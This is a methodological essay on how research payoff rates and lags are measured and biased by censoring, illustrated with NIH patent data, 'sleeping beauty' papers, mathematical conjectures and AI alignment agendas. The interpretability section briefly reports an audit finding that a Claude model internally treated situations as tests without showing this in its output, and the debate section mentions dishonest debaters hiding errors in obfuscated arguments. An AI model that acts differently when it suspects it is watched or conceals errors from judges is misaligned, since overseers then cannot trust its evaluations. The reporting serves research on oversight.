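The sample still has a little survivorship bias. Li and colleagues left out the NIH institutes for nursing and for minority health because they had found no company patents citing articles from those grants. They also left out the National Library of Medicine, which seldom funds outside researchers. Together the three account for less than 3% of the NIH budget. If their share of NIH grants is similar, including them would lower the 31% by about one percentage point.

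The end point also affects which kind of research seems to pay off. Li and colleagues found that patents cited articles from 35% of the grants aimed at a disease and 30% of the others. *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* (Hutchins, Davis and colleagues, 2019) followed every 1995 article in PubMed, the main index of medical literature, and found that about 25% were cited in a clinical trial or guideline within 20 years. The share was 30.4% for articles whose index terms concerned only humans and 14.1% for those with no human terms. The two studies define basic research differently, so they don't contradict each other. Still, a funder would conclude that basic research does about as well as applied research if it counted patents, but only half as well if it counted citations in clinical trials and guidelines.

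### Forward and backward shares

In August 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones published "The dual frontier" in *Science*. They counted a research article as linked to a patent if the patent cited it, or cited another article that cited it, and so on along the chain of citations. Issues in Science and Technology's *Beyond Patents* quotes their main results, that 61% of patents link back to an earlier research article and 80% of cited articles link forward to a later patent.

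The 61% is the share of patents that draw on published science, and the 80% is the share of articles that lead towards an invention. Neither can be worked out from the other. If ten patents all cite the same three articles out of a thousand, 100% of the patents link backward but 0.3% of the articles link forward. Project Hindsight and TRACES could produce only the backward kind of figure.

The forward figure needs two adjustments before it can be read as a payoff fraction. The first is for uncited articles, which its denominator leaves out. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) found 35.2 million Web of Science papers published from 1900 to 2011, of which 22.4 million, or 64%, had been cited at least once. If the same share held for the articles in "The dual frontier", 80% of cited articles would be about 51% of all articles. Hutchins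 and colleagues give both versions of their own figure, with 25% of all articles from 1995 reaching a clinical paper and 30% of those cited at least once.

Chains of citations are an even bigger problem, because they can easily connect a paper to a patent it contributed nothing to. Suppose each article is cited by five others, which are each cited by five more, and so on for three steps. The first article then has 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 descendants. Even if patents directly cite only 2% of articles, the chance that no patent cites any of the 155 is about 4%. Real descendants overlap, so the true chance is higher. TRACES had the same problem when tracing innovations back to earlier research.

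### Why recent lags look short

Recent grants and articles have had less time to attract a patent or a citation. Many studies measure lags only among items that a patent has already cited. In these right-truncated samples, recent items can only have short lags.

An invented example shows the effect on a trend. Every year, 100 lines of research start that will eventually pay off, 20 each after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 years, so the true average lag is always 15 years. A researcher downloads the database in 2020 and sorts the payoffs by the year the research started.

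| Year started | Lags recorded by 2020 | Share of eventual payoffs recorded | Average recorded lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 100% | 15 years |
| 2000 | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 80% | 12.5 years |
| 2005 | 5, 10, 15 | 60% | 10 years |
| 2010 | 5, 10 | 40% | 7.5 years |
| 2015 | 5 | 20% | 5 years |

The researcher would report that lags fell by two thirds in twenty years, although the true lags had not changed. Sorting the same lines by the year in which they paid off can produce the opposite trend. If the database begins with lines that started in 1980, a payoff in 1985 can only have a lag of 5 years, while payoffs in 2005 can have any of the five lags, so the average rises from 5 years to 15.

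A fairer comparison follows every group for the same length of time. In the table, 20 of the 100 lines from each year paid off within five years, so the trend is flat. But the researcher learns only about the first five years and has to ignore most of the database's records on the older lines.

### Correcting for the missing years

Economists who use patent citations to measure the value of inventions recognized early that recent patents have had less time to be cited. In 2001 Bronwyn Hall, Adam Jaffe and Manuel Trajtenberg released a large file of US patents and the citations between them through the National Bureau of Economic Research, and described two ways to correct for this problem.

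The fixed-effects method divides a patent's citations by the average for patents of the same year and field. A 2010 patent with 6 citations, in a group that averages 3, scores the same as a 1990 patent with 20 in a group that averages 10. This assumes that any difference in averages between years is an artefact. If the inventions of 1990 were more useful, the method removes that difference along with the effect of truncation. It works well for ranking patents of the same age but does not measure lags.

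The other method, which they called quasi-structural, estimates how citations are spread over a patent's life and uses that curve to predict the citations still to come. It also adjusts for later patents making more citations. In the invented example, 40% of the payoffs from the 1995 lines arrived within ten years. The 2010 lines have produced 40 payoffs in ten years, so the method divides 40 by 0.4 and correctly predicts 100 in total.

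This method assumes that the curve has the same shape for heavily cited patents as for obscure ones, and that the shape does not change over time. The second assumption makes the method useless for finding out whether lags are shrinking. If the lines from 2010 were twice as fast, with lags of 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 and 12.5 years, they would have produced 80 payoffs by 2020, and the method would predict 200. It would show twice as many payoffs when the same number were arriving sooner. The fixed five-year or ten-year window is also ambiguous, because a rise in the share paid off within ten years may come from quicker payoffs or from more of them.

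Scaling up also magnifies the effect of chance. Each payoff among the 2015 lines counts as five, so two or three lucky early ones would noticeably change the forecast. Scaling also leaves a patent with no citations so far at zero.

### Papers that nobody cited for fifty years

A sleeping beauty is a paper that gets few citations for years and then suddenly gets many. Ke and colleagues measured how closely each of their 22.4 million cited papers fitted this pattern. They drew a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they took the gap between the line and the actual citations and divided it by the actual citations (or by one, if there were none). The sum is the paper's "beauty coefficient". A paper with no citations in its first ten years and 20 in the next scores 90. If the 20 citations come after fifty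 years without any, it scores 490.

The highest score, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces. Its citations took off in 2002, as did those of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard way of simplifying data. A 1958 recipe for graphite oxide became popular in 2007, after physicists had isolated graphene and chemists wanted a way to make it in bulk. Among the top fifteen papers, the sleep before citations took off lasted 46 to 101 years, with a median of 67. The ranking favors such extremes because a long sleep raises the score, and a typical neglected paper never becomes popular.

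The delay often ended when researchers in another field found a use for the work. For about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. A study that counted uses only in the original field would have permanently recorded many of them as failures.

None of the top fifteen sleeping beauties in Ke and colleagues' study appeared after 1958. A paper from 1990 could have slept for at most 21 years by 2011, when the data ended, so it had little chance of ranking among them. Ke and colleagues accept that later papers had less chance to develop a long sleep, but reply that nearly 90% of papers had already passed their peak year for citations and declined steeply. However, a neglected paper that got two citations one year and one the next has also fallen to half its peak, and many of the sleeping beauties could have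 met this criterion before they woke.

Most neglected papers stay neglected. In *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, van Raan and Winnink (2019) looked at medical papers from 1980 to 2007 that averaged no more than one citation a year in their first five years. Over the next five years, about 4.3 million of these papers stayed below five citations a year. Another 5,247, roughly one in 800, reached that rate and counted as sleeping beauties. Including sleeps of up to twenty years about doubles the number of sleeping beauties. A paper that sleeps twice as long is about ten times less likely to wake.

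Calling every quiet paper a failure would therefore be right for more than 99% of papers. But the mistakes would include some of the most important ones, because 57% of the sleeping beauties from 2000 that woke after five years ended up among the most-cited tenth of medical papers from that year. It is safer to record a quiet line of research as still open, with a low and falling hazard. Hutchins and colleagues instead counted any article without a clinical citation as a negative when they trained a model to predict which articles clinicians would cite. Their training articles were 5 to 20 years old, and some of the younger ones, especially in basic research, would probably have been cited later. The four 1984 papers on the body clock that earned a Nobel Prize in 2017 had no clinical citations when they checked.

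*Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016), an earlier study in the same series, covered physics, chemistry and engineering, and reported that the time to a first patent citation had been getting shorter. But the average lag among papers that patents have cited will fall towards the present whether or not research is reaching patents faster, as in the invented example. Van Raan and Winnink report that a growing fraction of medical sleeping beauties are cited in a patent before other scientists take notice. This fraction is a better measure because the full sleep of every paper in the sample can be observed, provided the denominator is all the sleeping beauties of a given year. Dividing by only the ones that patents have cited so far would bring the truncation back.

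The number of ten-year sleepers that van Raan and Winnink counted rose from 75 among papers from 1980–84 to 194 among papers from 1998–2002, or from about 9 to 13 per 100,000 medical papers. Five-year sleepers increased faster, from about 36 to 109 per 100,000, so ten-year sleepers became rarer relative to them. Van Raan and Winnink think the most probable cause of this relative decline is that long sleeps are dying out, which is doubtful because ten-year sleepers became more common. Part of the increase in both groups may only reflect longer reference lists, which make it easier to reach five citations a year.

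### Uses and failures that leave no record

Medicine is a favourable field for patent records. Pierre Azoulay, one of the three researchers behind the NIH study, says in *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) that it is "hard to think of an innovation" in biomedicine without a patent. That is roughly true of drugs, but only two of the seven treatments and policies that Hanney and colleagues dated were drugs, and a patent search would probably miss the other five. Still, patents are the usual measure in much research on innovation. Issues in Science and Technology found that 11 of the 15 articles most relevant to innovation that *Management Science* had published since 2010 relied on them.

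Even within a company that patents heavily, patents are a selected sample. *Lifting the veil* (Criscuolo, Alexy and colleagues, 2018) uses the full list of about 40,000 inventions that employees of one large technology company disclosed over some twenty years. Employees had a legal duty to report every invention, so the list includes the ones that went nowhere. The company judged almost half of them not inventive enough to patent. It shelved almost 10% as inventive but not currently useful, and kept under 1% secret. Only 15% of the shelved inventions ever got a patent, but those that did were just as likely to become highly cited as the ones patented at once. So patent data leave out the weak inventions and some strong ones.

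Criscuolo and colleagues then repeated an earlier study of whether successful inventors go on to patent faster. Using only the patents, as the earlier researchers had to, they found that the least successful inventors were 49% less likely to patent than the most successful. To correct for selection, they used factors that affected whether the company filed a patent but had nothing to do with the invention's quality: the workload and diligence of the employee who assessed it, and whether the assessment fell near the end of the financial year, when the filing budget was running out. The gap shrank from 49% to 22%, and the difference in time between inventors with weak and strong records fell from 275 days to 182. Successful inventors still patented faster, but the patent sample had exaggerated the effect. Hardly anybody else who studies patents has a full list of inventions to check for this.

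Failed research is even harder to find. Ke, Hutchins and van Raan all start from published papers, so their denominators leave out projects that failed before anyone wrote them up, as many in the Sydney hospital cohort did. The NIH grant file is more complete because it includes grants that produced no paper. But the 69% of grants with no citation from a company's patent include failed projects, findings that somebody used without a patent, and work that a company may yet cite, and the file doesn't distinguish them.

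## Mathematical conjectures: a record that includes the unsolved cases

Mathematicians name and date their open problems and keep discussing the ones they cannot solve, so a list of conjectures lets anyone count the unfinished cases, which patent records lack. The end date is also clear, because it is the year in which somebody proves or disproves the conjecture. Since a disproof also settles the question, the payoff fraction should be close to 100%, apart from a few statements that the usual axioms can neither prove nor refute. That mostly removes the difficulty of telling slow lines of research from hopeless ones.

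### Two lists from Wikipedia

The best-known estimate of how long conjectures take to resolve comes from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In 2014 it collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were proposed and resolved, and in 2020 it updated the list. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports that a Kaplan–Meier curve, which counts each open conjecture for as long as it has been open, closely follows an exponential with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved each year, and the mean wait is 169 years. Bergal suggests the estimate as a starting point for guessing how long theoretical problems in AI will take, to the extent that they resemble problems in mathematics.

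Bergal's summary doesn't give the number of solved and open conjectures, but an earlier study of a similar list does. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, started from about 160 conjectures on Wikipedia and could date 144 of them. Mathematicians had settled 60 of these by January 2012, and 84 were still open. Hisano and Sornette's best simple model was a constant hazard of 1% a year, which gives a mean wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years. Bergal's rounded figure of "about 100 years" is a half-life, so it should be compared with the 69 years rather than the mean.

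Neither study provides much evidence about the shape of the curve. Bergal warns that the far end has few data points, and the spreadsheet function used for the fit ignores how many conjectures each point is based on. Hisano and Sornette tried four families of curve and found no significant difference in how well they fitted. The parameters they give imply a mean wait of 72 years under one family, 100 under the exponential, 137 under another and infinite under the last.

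### Six conjectures as they stood in 2020

The six conjectures below show what the open cases add. Four come from a table in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024). The table lists only proved conjectures, so it is a backward-traced sample. The other two were open in 2020. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859 (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Subhash Khot stated the Unique Games Conjecture, about the limits of efficient approximation, in 2002 (Huxiu, 2026, *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文*, a Chinese news article).

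| Conjecture | Posed | Proved | Wait by 2020, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1963 | 1971 | 8 |
| Weil | 1949 | 1973 | 24 |
| Burnside | 1902 | 1962 | 60 |
| Heawood | 1890 | 1968 | 78 |
| Unique Games | 2002 | Open | More than 18 |
| Riemann | 1859 | Open | More than 161 |

The four solved conjectures took an average of 42.5 years to solve. If the hazard is constant, its best estimate is the number of solutions divided by the total years that all six conjectures have been open. The solved ones were open for a total of 170 years and the two unsolved ones for 179, so the hazard is 4 ÷ 349, or 1.1% a year, and the mean time to solution is 87 years. Including the unsolved conjectures roughly doubles the estimated mean because they add years but no solutions.

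Six hand-picked cases can't establish a typical wait, but the longer list has the same bias, and growth in the number of new conjectures makes it worse. Hisano and Sornette found that this number grew by about 2% a year. If the true hazard were 1% a year, the waits of the solved conjectures would follow an exponential distribution with a rate of 3% a year, and averaging them would give 33 years instead of 100.

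In 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland gave even odds in *New Scientist* that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024. (The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.) They based the forecast on 18 solved problems, and a reader objected at the time that they had left out the unsolved ones. Hisano and Sornette used the longer list, which includes unsolved problems, and put the chance at 41%.

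That 41% still looks too high under their own model. It equals 1 − e^(−0.53), the chance that a problem posed in 1971, as P versus NP was, is solved within 53 years. But by 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 years. With a constant hazard of 1% a year, its chance of being solved in the remaining 12 years was 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%. It was still open at the end of 2024.

### Conjectures solved too soon to become famous

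Counting open conjectures corrects for right censoring but leaves a bias in the other direction. A conjecture proved within a year usually becomes a theorem in a paper and never appears on a list of notable conjectures. This left truncation makes the typical wait look longer than it is. Bergal notes that especially hard conjectures may be more notable. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list was missing many conjectures with waits of a few years to a few decades.

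Their figures give a rough idea of how many conjectures are missing. To reduce the problem, they dropped every case with a wait under 20 years, which seems to have left 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones. Their model, with a hazard of 1% and growth of 2%, implies that 45% of solved conjectures were solved in under 20 years and that 45% of open ones are less than 20 years old. The full list should therefore have had about 35 quick solutions and 66 young open conjectures, but it had 18 and 4. So about 80 conjectures are missing from a list of 144, even if no conjectures were easier to solve than a 1% hazard implies.

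Easy conjectures are probably common, and they change the answer much more. Suppose mathematicians pose 100 conjectures, of which 60 are easy, with a mean wait of 2 years, and 40 are hard, with a mean wait of 100 years. Half of the 100 are settled in a little over three years. Now suppose a conjecture becomes famous only if it is still open after ten years. Nearly all the easy ones have been settled by then, and about 37 conjectures become famous. Their median wait, counted from the year they were posed, is 78 years.

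The standard remedy is to start counting a conjecture as at risk only when it joins the list. This gives a fair estimate of the hazard after that point but no estimate of the hazard before it. It also requires the date each conjecture became well known, which neither study recorded. Hisano and Sornette's cut at 20 years is a cruder remedy that works if the hazard is constant, because the wait remaining after 20 years then has the same distribution as the whole wait.

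More recent records include some problems that were solved soon after they were posed. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of mathematical papers that made substantial use of AI, found 717 mentions of named open problems, of which 36 concerned problems posed in 2026. Some of those 36 may not have been solved, since 103 of the 717 records were still open and 93 were partly resolved. Few of the 36 would appear on a list of famous conjectures.

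Some problems listed as open may also have been solved. A website that collects problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős listed 685 of 1,105 as open on 31 October 2025. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that "open" here means roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched for a published solution and found none. If the search missed a solution in an obscure paper, the problem would be counted as censored, which would lengthen the estimated wait.

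### The proofs of 2026

All these estimates assume a constant hazard, meaning that an open conjecture was as likely to be settled in 1900 as in 2020. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous problems within months of each other.

| Problem | Posed | Settled | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance conjecture | 1946 | Disproved, May 2026 | 80 |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | Proved, October 2026 | 24 |
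| Unitary synthesis problem | 2007 | Solved, October 2026 | 19 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Proved, November 2026 | 167 |

The unit-distance conjecture concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The Algorithmic Bridge dates it to Erdős in 1946, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes the AI-generated disproof. Fortune (2026) reported that a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, followed in July. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reported on 9 September that OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem the day before.

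OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of 372 results on 6 October, including the Unique Games proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, confirms that the proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The release also included an answer to the unitary synthesis problem, which asks whether a quantum computer with the right source of answers can carry out any quantum operation efficiently. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed the problem, and most researchers had expected the opposite answer.

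Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with its model Claude, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after volunteers had confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis and several independent programs had checked the proof. The end date is therefore unusually firm.

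Recent failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis would have been a poor guide to how close the proof was. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had improved a result about the zeta function, which is central to the hypothesis, but could not resolve the hypothesis.

These famous cases are a sample of successes, so they can't show how far the hazard rose. Measuring that requires the number of problems attempted, which OpenAI published. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company had posed about 4,000 open problems to its model. Of the 372 results, 63% fully solved the problem, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. (OpenAI withdrew three papers soon after the release and repaired 14, too few to matter here.) According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the model on 28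 August. At a hazard of 1% a year, about four of the 4,000 problems would have been solved in the 39 days between that date and the release.

The comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat, because most of the 4,000 problems were less famous than those on Wikipedia and probably already had a higher hazard. The success rate also depends heavily on which problems are chosen. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had implied a rate of 45%, against 9% here. But a list of more important problems shows a similar jump. The release included apparent proofs for 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. At a hazard of 1% a year, solving 90 of them would have taken about 20 years.

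Part of the increase came from attention to neglected problems. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website popularised them, and the solutions slightly modified well-known techniques. The paper lists the unit-distance conjecture among the exceptions. Neglect cannot explain the case of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 160 years.

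Human mathematicians were still making progress on related problems, and competition affected when they published. Huxiu reports that Dor Minzer of MIT and two students had proved a weaker relative of the Unique Games Conjecture. They were still writing it up on 11 September when they heard that OpenAI might have the full result, and they posted a 95-page draft three days later. Without the rumour, the recorded wait for their result might have been months longer.

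### Why correct censoring gave no protection

On Bergal's curve, a conjecture that was open in 2020 had a 3.5% chance of being settled by 2026 and a 5.8% chance by 2030. If the hazard jumped to 10% a year at the start of 2026 and stayed there, the chance by 2030 would be 35%. Data up to 2020 could not have distinguished these two cases.

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the hazard at each age by pooling conjectures from different centuries, and it assumes that an open conjecture's future will resemble the past of others that reached the same age. But the 2026 change depended on the calendar year rather than on a conjecture's age, so it reached the unitary synthesis problem at age 19 and the Riemann hypothesis at age 167.

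The six conjectures in the earlier example show that a correct method can give a worse estimate than a crude average. In 2020 the average wait was 42.5 years for the solved cases alone, and including the open ones raised the estimate to 87. By the end of 2026 all six were settled, after an average wait of 60 years. The crude average was closer only because the open conjectures were solved much sooner than the past suggested.

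An analyst can look for such changes by dividing the record into periods and comparing the number of solutions in each with the number of conjectures open at the time. Hisano and Sornette found that solutions had grown by about 3.5% a year since 1850, compared with 2% for new conjectures. The hazard may already have been rising, although a list that began with few old problems would show the same pattern for a while. A split by period would show the 2026 jump after it happened, but a split made in 2025 would have shown at most a gentle rise.

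A forecaster also cannot simply assume that the 2026 rate will continue. The model failed to fully solve about 94% of the 4,000 problems, and those are probably harder on average than the ones it solved, so the same model would do worse on them. A stronger model might do much better. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the event "has no precedent in the history of science". If so, there are no earlier jumps to use for estimating how often they happen or how long the higher hazard lasts.

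## Alignment agendas followed from their start dates

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Developers train modern systems instead of writing out rules, so they have to convey what they want through examples, ratings or rewards. A system can score well on those while doing something nobody wanted. Researchers tend to organise this work into alignment agendas, which are sustained programmes with a shared aim and method. An agenda is harder to follow than a mathematical conjecture because nobody records the day it begins, and its supporters and critics often disagree about whether it has worked.

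### One success traced back

Learning from human feedback is the field's most obvious success, and developers now use it in some form to train most chatbots. The modern version dates from June 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short clips of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which was better. A separate model learned to predict these choices, and the agent used the predictions as its reward. People had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it a complicated new behaviour.

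OpenAI later applied the procedure to text, training its InstructGPT models on people's rankings of several answers to the same request. It released them in January 2022. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in much the same way, followed in November 2022. It gained 100 million users within two months, according to the *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since about 2003.

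The 2017 method had precursors. In 2008 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, described TAMER, in which an agent learns to predict the approval or disapproval of a person watching it. In 2011 Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had an agent learn from a person's ranking of its demonstrations. According to the 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, the 2017 work extended earlier preference-based methods to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. The lag depends on which of these researchers the tracer counts as first.

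| Start date | Years to InstructGPT (January 2022) | Years to ChatGPT (November 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from a trainer's approval, 2008 | 13 | 14 |
| Learning from ranked demonstrations, 2011 | 10 | 11 |
| Human preferences with deep learning, 2017 | Just under 5 | Just over 5 |

Even 2008 isn't a natural start date. Christiano and colleagues turned choices between clips into scores using a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Counting from that publication would make the lag 70 years.

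The best start date for the alignment agenda is probably 2017, when people whose aim was alignment adopted the method. But that choice leaves out nine years in which other people did much of the groundwork, and a new agenda may have no such work to build on. Part of the remaining five-year lag is the time that language models took to become good. Dialogue systems were still far from human performance in 2018, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei noted in *AI safety via debate*, so there was little point in using human feedback to turn one into an assistant.

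Someone who works backward from ChatGPT also misses other research that began in 2017. For example, MIRI started a major research push that year, and its leaders had given up on it by the end of 2020.

### MIRI's two programmes

MIRI is unusually easy to follow forward in time because it has published a dated history of its changes of plan. According to a strategy update (MIRI, 2024), it concentrated from 2013 on agent foundations, mathematical work on how an ideal agent would reason, make decisions and predict its own behaviour. It hoped that people who understood agents in general could design an advanced one they could rely on.

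In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a more engineering-heavy set of ideas. Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor the founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI had decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results private, so someone who studied the field only through its papers would hardly know the programme had existed.

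MIRI's agent foundations work continued with a small team that MIRI did not try to expand. In January 2024 MIRI judged it very unlikely that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and it made policy and public communication its priorities as a result. In June 2024 it announced that the agent foundations team would leave and continue as independent researchers. As AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work could produce significant results in time. MIRI still supported a small amount of in-house technical alignment research at the end of 2025 (MIRI 2025).

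The leaders were comparing how long the theory would take with how long remained before AI systems became smarter than people. They did not announce that the theory was wrong. In autumn 2023, a poll of most MIRI researchers found a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. An agenda can lose its funder because the deadline has moved closer, even if it is progressing at the same rate as before.

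This makes the line hard to record in a forward cohort. Censoring it in June 2024 would assume that its prospects were the same as those of agendas that kept their funding, but MIRI's leaders thought they were worse. Recording a failure would also be wrong, because the researchers carried on. Following the researchers after they leave the institution would be better, but a study based on grants or organisations would not do this.

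One reader of the January 2024 update thought the record was too thin to support MIRI's pessimism. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. They also said that conceptual breakthroughs, such as Einstein's in 1905, can look from outside like no progress until they arrive. If so, the hazard (the chance of success in a given year, if none has come yet) is far from constant for this kind of research, and eleven years without visible progress are little evidence about the twelfth. But this argument applies equally well to a hopeless line of research.

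### Debate, eight years on

Learning from human feedback works only when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In 2018, Irving and his colleagues proposed debate for questions that are too hard for people to judge this way. Two AI agents each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which agent said the most true and useful things. Developers would train both agents to win. The method assumes that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

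The theoretical support for debate is an analogy with computational complexity. A judge with limited time who checks a proposed answer can handle the class of problems called NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can handle PSPACE, a class that includes NP and, most researchers believe, far harder problems. Suppose that one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below some huge number, too many for the judge to count. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the other debater, Bob, points to that half. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

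The experimental evidence in 2018 was much more modest. Two debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to the judge, a weak image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Irving and colleagues left debates in ordinary language to later work.

Since then researchers have mostly been fixing weaknesses in the method. In December 2020 Beth Barnes, who had been running debate experiments with human participants at OpenAI, described obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addressed a different problem. The original scheme assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and that the system was deterministic. The paper's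 protocols require only a polynomial number of steps from the honest debater, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many, and they also cover systems that behave randomly. The same three researchers also worked on a 2025 protocol meant to avoid obfuscated arguments.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* appeared the same year (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and sketching one is still far from having a developer rely on it. Work continued with *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026) and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

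Debate is therefore still unresolved after eight years. We would expect to see steady repair whether or not the agenda eventually works. The research also depends heavily on Geoffrey Irving, who helped write the 2018, 2023, 2025 and February 2026 papers. If he had moved to another subject in 2020, a historian might now list debate among the abandoned ideas for reasons unrelated to its merit.

### The retreat from full understanding

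Mechanistic interpretability seeks to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour by examining its internal parts. The agenda dates from about 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI proposed mapping the small groups of connected neurons that perform recognisable functions in image networks. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he hoped the field could succeed before models "reach an overwhelming level of power".

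Individual neurons were hard to interpret because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that when a network has too few neurons, unrelated concepts have to share them. To separate the concepts, many researchers trained a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the network's activity as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once.

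In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and made the method a lower priority. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists the report. In December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on specific safety problems and testing its progress on them. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described some case studies that had influenced him, beginning with Anthropic's interpretability work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

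A year later Anthropic made a similar change. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reported that the team now favoured work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning will catch less. Lindsey added that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in its production monitors, although the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

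In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues described one such tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model writes a description of a snapshot of another model's internal activity, and a third model tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. The describing and rebuilding models are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Anthropic had used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating a situation as a test but its output did not show this. Because the audit came before the paper, the lag from publication to first use is negative, as with the blood-pressure drug captopril in the medical cohort.

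Researchers still disagree about whether the original aim has failed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread its early evidence. He attributes the confusing neurons in the best-studied image network mostly to flaws in its design and to weak tools. When he made ordinary improvements to the design, without changing the network's size or training data, he found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. If this holds for large language models, researchers left the direct study of neurons too early, and a line of research that would have counted as abandoned in 2024 is open again.

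### Scores that depend on the end point

OpenAI's Superalignment team also belongs in the set. The company launched it in 2023 to solve the alignment problem within four years and disbanded it in 2024 after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. The closure is weak evidence about the science, since a line of research can end because its sponsor lost interest.

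The table scores six programmes as of December 2026. The "paper" column counts only published results that show some part of the idea working, even in a small example.

| Programme and start | Paper | Adoption by a developer | Proof that it prevents serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agent foundations, 2013 | Paid off | Unfinished, outside MIRI since 2024 | Unfinished |
| Learning from human feedback, 2017 | Paid off, 2017 | Paid off, 2022 | Unfinished |
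| MIRI's engineering push, 2017 | Abandoned, 2020 | Abandoned, 2020 | Abandoned, 2020 |
| Debate, 2018 | Paid off, 2018 | Unfinished | Unfinished |
| Mechanistic interpretability, 2020 | Paid off, 2020 | Paid off, 2025 | Unfinished |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 | Paid off, 2023 | Abandoned, 2024 | Abandoned, 2024 |

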